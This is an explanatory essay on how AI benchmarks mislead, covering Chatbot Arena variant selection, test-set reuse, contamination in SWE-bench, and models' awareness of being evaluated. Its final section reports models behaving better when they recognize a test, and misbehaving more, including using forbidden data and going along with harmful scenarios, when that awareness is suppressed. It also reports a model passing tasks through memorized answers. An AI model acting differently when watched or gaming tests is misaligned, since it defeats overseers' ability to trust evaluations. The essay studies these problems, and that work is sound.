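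To estimate how much such data help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the leaderboard. It then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, an earlier Meta model, on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the leaderboard. GPT-4o judged the answers instead of human voters. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

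| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent is the "112 per cent" gain in the paper's abstract. If human voters agreed with the judge, it would equal roughly 200 rating points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a fixed test with an AI judge does not represent the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard by citing its 98.6 per cent correlation with the leaderboard's rankings. But a correlation across existing models does not show that a change in training that raises one score will raise the other by a similar amount.

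The flat MMLU scores do not prove overfitting either, because training on conversations might make a model better at conversation without teaching it more facts. The experiment makes it plausible that the data gives a large advantage, but measuring that advantage on the leaderboard would require human votes.

### How much luck the best of 27 has

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. Each variant has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one does so is 46 per cent. On average, the best score will be 2.0 standard errors too high.

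A score's standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, assuming evenly matched opponents with known ratings and ignoring ties. After 1,000 votes, the fewest that the operators accept before listing a model, it is 11 points. The table shows how far the winner's score exceeds its true rating, on average, when all the variants are equally good.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
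|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Most of the excess comes from the first ten variants, and quadrupling the votes halves it. The operators ran their own simulation of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each and found an excess of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. The table's figure would be somewhat lower if the calculation allowed for ties.

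Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, but the figures conflict. One passage puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants, another at about 50 points from 20. Picking the best variant would produce those gains only if the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. With 1,000 votes per variant, voting error alone can't spread scores that widely. The operators made this objection in the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and they seem to be right about the size of the luck.

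The Cohere team also tried the tactic on the leaderboard itself. It submitted the same small model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. That 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring variant.

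### What a fresh test removes

Real variants differ in their appeal to voters, so the winner's lead is part luck and part true appeal. If the standard deviation is 11 points for voting error and 20 for true appeal, the best of 27 variants will score about 46 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points come from luck and the other 35 from true appeal. If the developer tests the winner again with new voters and counts only their votes, its lead will shrink to about 35 points on average.

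But those 35 points may not come from better answers. Suppose three quarters of the variance in appeal comes from length, formatting and tone, and one quarter from how useful the answers are. Then about 26 of the 35 points reflect style and nine reflect usefulness. New votes cannot separate the two effects, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones.

Repeating the heart recordings in CAST would likewise have corrected for lucky readings and still found fewer premature beats, without revealing the extra deaths.

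Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd probably had more to do with style than luck. A lucky gain of 13 to 22 points is unlikely to explain a drop that large, and the published answers show how different the experimental version's style was. But without the other variants' scores, nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard team can work out exactly how much each contributed.

Arena's operators can correct for some voter preferences once they have identified them. The *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in one new type of session favoured the answer on the left, and that the operators adjusted the scores to offset this. In June 2026 they launched a separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks. It uses signals such as whether users download the agent's files or have to try again. These signals are closer to usefulness than a vote between two answers, but they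 are still surrogates.

### The operators' reply and the present rules

LMArena's operators denied favouring anyone. They said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. They had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024, but they promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.

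They also disputed the figures on data, putting the share of open models at 40.9 per cent rather than the 8.8 per cent they attributed to the paper. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The 8.8 per cent covers only fully open-source models, and adding those with downloadable weights brings the paper's own total to 38.6 per cent.

The operators also defended the selection of variants, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences. The defence is fair to the extent that people vote for the answers that serve them best. It is slightly at odds with the operators' criticism of Meta for customizing a model to please voters, although that criticism was mainly about disclosure.

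In their reply, Chatbot Arena's operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The "preliminary" label they introduced in September 2025 covers more models, because it applies to any model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases. However, the label stays until the model has received "enough" fresh votes, with no fixed number.

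Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Developers may still test several variants before release, with no stated limit except the site's capacity. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they may withdraw a variant. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it completes the test and publishes the score, and the model must stay available for 30 days. A developer who wants an early score for a model about to be released must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. This condition, already present in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), would have directly addressed the Llama 4 problem.

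The policy does not specify whether the earlier votes still count once a score stops being preliminary. If the best of 27 equally good variants is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes still leaves it about eight points too high, whereas discarding the old votes removes the excess. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

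Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant a developer submits and cap the number tested at once, perhaps at three. Of their recommendations, these two would do most to limit hidden selection, but Arena has not adopted either.

### Registration, disclosure and retesting

Drug companies also choose among many compounds, but they cannot run 27 large trials and report only the best. TREAT, the darbepoetin trial, needed 4,038 patients. Testing 27 variants on Arena with 3,000 votes each takes 81,000 votes from volunteers, about 0.1% of Arena's total.

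Registration lets outsiders notice an unreported drug trial and ask what happened to its results. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients, and US law has required registration of most later-stage drug trials since 2007. Even without a register, a large trial is difficult to hide because it involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients. But an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing.

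A fresh test of the chosen variant can serve much of the same purpose as registration. If only the fresh result counts, readers don't need to correct for luck by finding out how many variants the developer tried. Such a test may take years for a drug, but a chatbot needs only a few thousand more votes. This approach works only if the developer releases the version it tested and cannot discard a disappointing result and try again.

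Disclosing every variant helps with the problem that a fresh test doesn't solve. An outsider with all 27 scores could estimate how much the variants really differed by subtracting the variance due to voting error from the variance of the scores. An outsider who also had the answers could check whether the winner's answers were more accurate or only longer and more cheerful. This information is probably more useful for AI than for drugs, because developers can easily change a model's style. Arena already gives each private variant its own label, so it could publish the scores without naming unreleased products.

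Developers could avoid such a rule by choosing among variants privately, with an AI judge that imitates Arena's voters. Registering every internal test would also be impractical, because developers test models continually during training. Registration makes more sense for tests used to decide whether to release a model, with the version, tasks and scoring method fixed in advance. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several reforms that have improved the social and behavioural sciences to varying degrees, but registration does not guarantee better research.

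Disclosing every variant's results matters most when the harm is rare. Suppose that each of 27 variants gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. About ten variants will give no dangerous answers. If the developer picks one of those ten and tests it on 1,000 new prompts, it still has a 37 per cent chance of giving none. The combined results for all 27 variants would include about 27 dangerous answers, which is good reason to doubt that the chosen one is safe.

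## ImageNet and SWE-bench Verified: what happens when a test set is reused

Chatbot Arena can collect fresh votes, but most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions. Researchers may test thousands of models on those questions, keeping whatever raises the score and building the next model on it. Statisticians worried that this would gradually make the scores meaningless, because researchers would be fitting their models to the particular questions in the test. They call it adaptive overfitting when a gain comes from choosing models by their score on a test and does not carry over to fresh tests.

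The worry about reusing test sets proved largely unfounded for the image classifiers of the 2010s. Benchmarks for language models have had worse problems, mostly for reasons other than reuse.

### How far reuse could distort a score

How much error test reuse can introduce depends on whether researchers use earlier scores to design later models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard results for a test with *n* questions and *k* models. If researchers choose all the models before seeing any scores, the largest error among the scores grows roughly as √((log *k*)/*n*). If they let earlier scores guide them, it can grow roughly as √(*k*/*n*), which is much faster as *k* increases.

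Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin tosses, so nobody can expect to score above 50 per cent. A researcher who fills in 1,000 answer sheets at random and reports the best one will score about 51.6 per cent. The researcher can do better by reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 per cent, which makes each sheet slightly better than chance on these questions. A final sheet that gives the majority answer from the adjusted sheets to each question combines these slight advantages and scores about 60 per cent, but it would score only about 50 per cent on new questions.

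| Random answer sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

Researchers can make this mistake without meaning to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every record a random label. They used half the records for training and held out the other half as a test. They then picked attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out records, though its true accuracy was 50 per cent. The score was too high because they had already used the held-out records to choose the attributes, a step that looks like good practice.

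The same team proposed a reusable holdout, in which researchers never see the held-out data and can query it only through a program.

1. A researcher develops a model on the training data and asks the program to check its score.
2. The program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the program returns the training score. The researcher learns that the scores agree and almost nothing else about the held-out data.
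4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with a small random error added, and takes one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also varies the threshold at random so that nobody can work out the held-out score by probing for the exact cut-off. This method removed the false gain on the random records. In theory, it can answer a very large number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

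With the settings in the proof, though, the guarantee requires about 69 million held-out examples to keep 1,000 answers within five points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment, with a threshold of four points, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to four points. That error is too large for ranking the top models on a leaderboard where they differ by less than one point.

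### New photographs for ImageNet

By 2019 researchers had competed for almost ten years on two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, so if reusing a test set ruins it, the damage should have shown up in these two. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. They then ran a wide range of existing models on 10,000 new photographs for ImageNet and 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10.

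| Model | Original test | New test | Rank, original / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 / 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 / 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 / 64 |

Every model did worse, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than the sampling error of about one point. But the order of the models hardly changed. The later models also lost slightly fewer points than the earlier ones, although overfitting should have hurt them most, since their designers had more old scores to learn from.

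The new photographs were probably just harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, which differed in how many workers had to agree that a photograph matched its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version in the table, 3.2 points lower for another, and 2.1 points higher for the one that required the most agreement. The labels were correct in all three versions. A minor choice about which photographs to include could therefore move the scores by 14 points.

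Each point gained on the original test brought about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. This is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks, because a model that starts near 100 per cent naturally loses fewer points on a harder test. Recht and colleagues allow for this by converting each accuracy into a position on a bell curve. The simplest version of their model of difficulty assumes that a harder test moves every model down the curve by the same distance. By that measure, both CIFAR-10 models in the table fell by 0.45 standard deviations. On ImageNet the best model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31. The best model therefore scored about a point and a half lower than expected, which is not much more than sampling error. The later models had not overfitted much, though they were no more robust than the earlier ones.

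The study could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing for that requires new questions from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### The Kaggle competitions

On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, teams submit answers to a whole test set but see their scores on only part of it until the competition ends. Kaggle divides the questions at random, so the public and private parts should be equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

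In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the private scores followed the public ones closely. In the remaining competition, the organizers had not properly randomized the split of questions. Two more competitions showed a large gap between public and private scores among the top tenth of submissions. One had only 90 questions in its public test, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

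There was some overfitting, however. In the four most popular competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were often larger than chance would produce. These gaps were clearest among the top submissions and least clear among teams' first submissions, as we would expect from adaptive overfitting. The effect was usually smaller than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues could detect gaps too small to matter in practice because some of the tests had hundreds of thousands of questions.

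There are several explanations for why the damage was so small.

- Large tests tolerate a lot of comparison. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could fix 257,397 models in advance, test them all on ImageNet's 50,000 images, and still have a 95 per cent chance that every score was within a point of the truth.
- Models resemble each other. Two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about an image 85 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent if they had made their mistakes independently. A near copy of an old model has little chance of a new lucky score.
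- Researchers may ignore most of the feedback. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that gives competitors less information to exploit. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers follow a similar rule without being told to, by building only on models that beat the previous best.
- Many possible answers make guessing harder. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test with more categories is more difficult to exploit through its scores, and ImageNet has 1,000.

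Recht and colleagues had little evidence for preferring one explanation to another, and several could be true together. Small tests remain at risk. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings of a model. About 40 per cent of the searches ended on a setting that scored better on the test used for the search but did worse on new data.

### Language models that have read the answers

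All four explanations assume that researchers learn about a test only through its scores. But developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which may contain the test questions and answers. This is called contamination, and it can add far more to a score than the point or so that selection added on Kaggle.

*CoEval* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 100 per cent on them, while GPT-4o mini, a far more capable model from OpenAI, scored 84.5. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74 per cent and GPT-4o mini 81. With only 100 questions, that seven-point difference could be chance, but the small model's 26-point fall could not. Some of the fall occurred because the fresh questions were harder. Before the training, the small model scored 62.5 per cent on the old questions and 53 on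 the fresh ones. Allowing for this, memorization accounts for about 16 points of the fall. The training also taught the model some science, since its score on the fresh questions rose from 53 to 74.

A developer may contaminate a model by accident. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that a single copy of a test in the training data was enough to push a model's prediction error on that test below the minimum expected without contamination. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 344 million parameters, so the threshold may differ for larger ones.

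### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, consists of programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before programmers addressed it. The model edits the code and passes if hidden tests succeed. Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many AI developers reported scores on it when they announced new models.

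OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit in which engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the hidden tests required a particular implementation. The tests for one problem required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug using any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

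The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a model had trouble with. It corresponds to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent. But a model that solved all the others would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9, so further progress would have had to come largely from problems that no model could fairly solve.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not call for but the hidden tests required. It had apparently learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI does not say how many of the 31 problems the model solved by remembering details like this.

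OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three had seen at least some of the material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the share of contaminated problems is unclear. Recall tests can also produce false positives and false negatives. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which discusses both, cites work by Liu and colleagues on models that complete text word for word without having explicitly trained on it. But exact line numbers are hard to explain that way.

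OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
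|---|---|---|
| Size of benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers examined | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged defective | 82 | 249 by engineers; 200 by AI agents with a researcher |
| Share of the benchmark | At least 16% | 34%; 27% |
| Best score OpenAI cites | 80.9% | 80.3% |

If a third of the tasks are broken, a model can't score 80 per cent by solving the sound tasks alone. Some tests were too lenient and passed incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. A model that solved every sound task and every lenient one would still score only about 75 per cent. The other five points must come from tasks that the engineers considered too strict, too vague or misleading. The model may have guessed what the tests checked for, or remembered it, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. OpenAI's earlier check had found some contamination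 in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in Verified.

### Three faults and their drug counterparts

These cases involve three separate faults: models selected on the test set, leaked answers and defective scoring. The faults also matter outside the industry. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

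| Fault | Does a private test fix it? | Does a renewed test fix it? | Nearest drug counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the test | Only if developers see few scores | Yes, until developers select on the new scores | Reporting the best of many analyses of one trial |
| Leaked answers | Yes, while the questions stay secret | Yes, for models trained before the questions appeared | None |
| Defective scoring | No | Only if the scoring improves too | A faulty laboratory test |

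Medicine is partly protected against selection because each new trial enrols new patients, which makes it a fresh test. Drug developers also do not have to worry about leaked answers, because a molecule contains no information about the patients in its next trial. The history of surrogate endpoints therefore offers less guidance on contamination than on the other two faults.

Drug trials suffer from bad measurement, but randomization limits the damage. If a laboratory test reads too high for everyone, the difference between the two groups may still be accurate. Similarly, a broken programming task that every model fails lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. But a model that has seen the answers can pass a task that a better model fails, as GPT-5.2 may have done with `edit_only`. Defective scoring makes leaked answers more useful, and fixing either fault would reduce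 the harm from the other.

### Private and renewed tests

OpenAI now argues for tests that experts write privately. In its benchmark GDPval, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, which costs much more than collecting problems from public code. Private questions don't stay entirely secret, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send them to the developer's computers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks, as they could with SWE-bench, so users must trust the test's owner to look for broken questions.

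The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises benchmark organizers to keep several test sets and retire one after each round, so that researchers can then use it for tuning. Recent results suggest that new questions reduce contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removed a wrong option from multiple-choice questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill in its exact wording. A model cannot deduce the wording of a wrong answer, so success suggests that it has seen the question before. All three models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

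Developers can also keep an old test and remove the questions that a model seems to remember. Anthropic did this when it reported Claude Opus 4.7's results on three versions of SWE-bench, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). This takes less work than writing new questions, but the tests for recall miss some questions the model remembers and flag others it doesn't. The developer also decides which questions to leave out.

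New questions do not help much if they are collected in the same way as the old ones. SWE-bench Pro was newer than Verified and apparently less contaminated, but its tasks and tests also came from the history of existing software. Programmers had written those tests to check one particular change, and many of the tests rejected other correct solutions, as in Verified.

Renewing a test set also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Recht and colleagues tried hard to copy ImageNet, but models still scored 11 to 14 points lower on their version. If a new model scores ten points lower on this year's questions than its predecessor did on last year's, the model may be worse or the questions may be harder. To find out which, evaluators have to run the old model on the new questions too.

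Even a secret, fresh and correctly scored test may be a poor guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 95 per cent of hateful prompts and 85 per cent of sexual ones on one benchmark. It failed about three times as often on sexual prompts, and sexual requests were also about 42 times as common as hateful ones in a large collection of real conversations. If the model refused at the same rates there, it would answer about 130 sexual requests for every hateful one.

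## Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol: models that respond to the test

The estimate for Claude 3 Haiku assumes that the model refuses as often in real conversations as it does on a benchmark. It may not, because a language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including any signs of a test. Of all the differences between drugs and AI models, this sensitivity to signs of testing has the weakest counterpart in medicine.

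People easily confuse four claims about such models. A model may recognize a test, it may say so, it may behave differently as a result, and it may do this in pursuit of a goal, such as avoiding retraining. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. A shop assistant who guesses that a customer is an inspector may say nothing and serve them like everyone else. An assistant who does become more polite may just be nervous. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

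### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having 12 language models try to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After reading a transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation probably came from a benchmark. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. Different models respond best to different wordings, so the team used a fifth of the transcripts to choose each model's questions from a pool of 20.

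Li and colleagues report the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three evaluations score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real conversations score 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The evaluation scores higher in eight of the nine possible evaluation-conversation pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

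The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company scored highest. The share of transcripts that Opus 4.6 classifies correctly may differ from 89 per cent, because it also depends on the threshold for calling a transcript a test.

These figures measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. They also found that all the judging models they compared rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than conversations with other models, and that such differences accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores on real conversations. This biases the measurement, because some of the apparent skill at spotting tests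 is a reaction to the style of the model that wrote the replies.

A model can also give different answers about the same task depending on the question. When the team asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind tasks from GDPval and a small version of SWE-bench, it almost always said they were practical work. When asked about their origin, it usually said they came from a test. Both answers are reasonable because these benchmarks consist of realistic work.

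### Saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to search that reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared this measure with direct questions in its tests of three Claude models. Anthropic published the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how it tested the model.

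| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identified a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The last two rows suggest that Opus 4.6 noticed tests more often than the older models but mentioned them less. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that it noticed them less often.

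Many models rarely say that they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few such remarks, and argues that models probably sometimes notice tests without saying so.

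Researchers can look for unstated awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with downloadable weights and found in each a pattern of activations that separated benchmark questions from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. But when GPT-5.4 read the six models' answers, it found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of them. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal pattern and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. Adding the pattern artificially did make the models mention tests more, so the two are connected, but neither is a good measure of the other. The internal pattern may also reflect differences in topic and wording between benchmark questions and chats, rather than awareness of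 being tested.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such internal methods work. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They could then use the sign to check what each method detected. They tried ten simple classifiers, 22 readouts of another type and a second model trained to describe activations in words, and none consistently did better than chance.

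The section sign also showed which tests the model recognized. It appeared in 91 per cent of answers on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, but in none on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. When the instructions stated that the session was an evaluation, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94 per cent. The model had evidently learned to recognize exam questions as tests, but took harmful requests for ordinary use. Although this result comes from one specially trained model, it is a reason to measure recognition separately for each test.

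### Behaving differently

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* contains some of the best evidence that recognizing a test can change what a model does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version deceived strategically in 0 per cent of cases, compared with up to 12 per cent, depending on the task, for the comparison models. The early version also referred unambiguously to being evaluated 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some tests, it was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed awareness of the test. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness was partly responsible for the low rate of deception.

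This correlation has the same weakness as the link between premature heartbeats and death. If a scenario is crude enough for the model to recognize it as a test, the right action may also be obvious.

Anthropic therefore intervened directly on the model's activations, using a technique called steering. Researchers record the activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one, and subtract one set from the other. The difference approximates how the model internally represents fiction as opposed to reality. They then suppress this pattern while the model works and check whether its behaviour changes. As a control, they also suppress random patterns of the same strength.

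Anthropic tried this on Sonnet 4.5 with 50 scenarios in which another model tempted it to misbehave. Suppressing several of the test-related patterns made it mention tests less and misbehave more, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of suppressing random patterns. In one scenario, the model could improve its results by training on user data labelled "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but when researchers suppressed a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. The same pattern had grown stronger during training on scenarios designed to tempt the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes a similar result for e-mails meant to draw the model into blackmail.

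Even with these patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. The extra misbehaviour was mostly going along with harmful instructions, not pursuing harmful aims unprompted. Suppression may weaken a model's general ability to notice that something is suspicious, making it worse at spotting fraud as well as tests. Anthropic raised this possibility when it repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6.

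In Opus 4.6, only one of the four patterns tested had a sizeable effect when suppressed, again mainly making the model more willing to assist with misuse. In scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, misconduct stayed near zero whichever pattern Anthropic suppressed. But the model may have behaved well because it still recognized the test. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated its remarks about tests, but another method of reading the activations still found fairly frequent signs of awareness.

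### The assessment that Apollo did not give

Apollo received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. In preliminary testing it found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's behaviour without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. The statement it wrote with Anthropic says the testing should not count as evidence "for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6" (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend).

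This decision was sensible, because a clean result doesn't show whether a model is dangerous if the model would behave well in the test either way. Kaur made the same argument about safety tests with too little statistical power, but a larger sample would not have helped Apollo.

Apollo reported "high levels" of stated awareness in the same model for which AISI measured 2.3 per cent. AISI's scenarios imitated research work inside an AI company, while Apollo used different tests, so the rate of stated awareness evidently depends a good deal on the test. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had clearly recognized all three as tests.

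Other experiments have found smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues (2026), whose work Donnelly and colleagues summarize, inserted or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of several models with downloadable weights, and the answers hardly changed. Schoen and colleagues (2025), however, made similar edits and did change how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering affected safety-related behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, across models. In the system card for the newer Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports considerably more stated awareness than in its earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects".

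Some of this disagreement may come from the methods. If recognition affects behaviour directly, deleting the sentence that mentions it will change behaviour less than suppressing the internal pattern will. That would reconcile Knecht's results with the steering experiments, though not with Schoen's results. Recognizing a test probably improves the behaviour of some models on some tests, but nobody can yet predict by how much, so an evaluator has to check each combination of model and test.

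### Whether the model has a goal

A model doesn't have to be scheming to behave better in tests. Anthropic points out in the Sonnet 4.5 card that recognizing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. Training can also produce the effect. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it behaves well in artificial scenarios, the model may behave well mainly in such scenarios, much as choosing among variants on Chatbot Arena favours whatever voters like.

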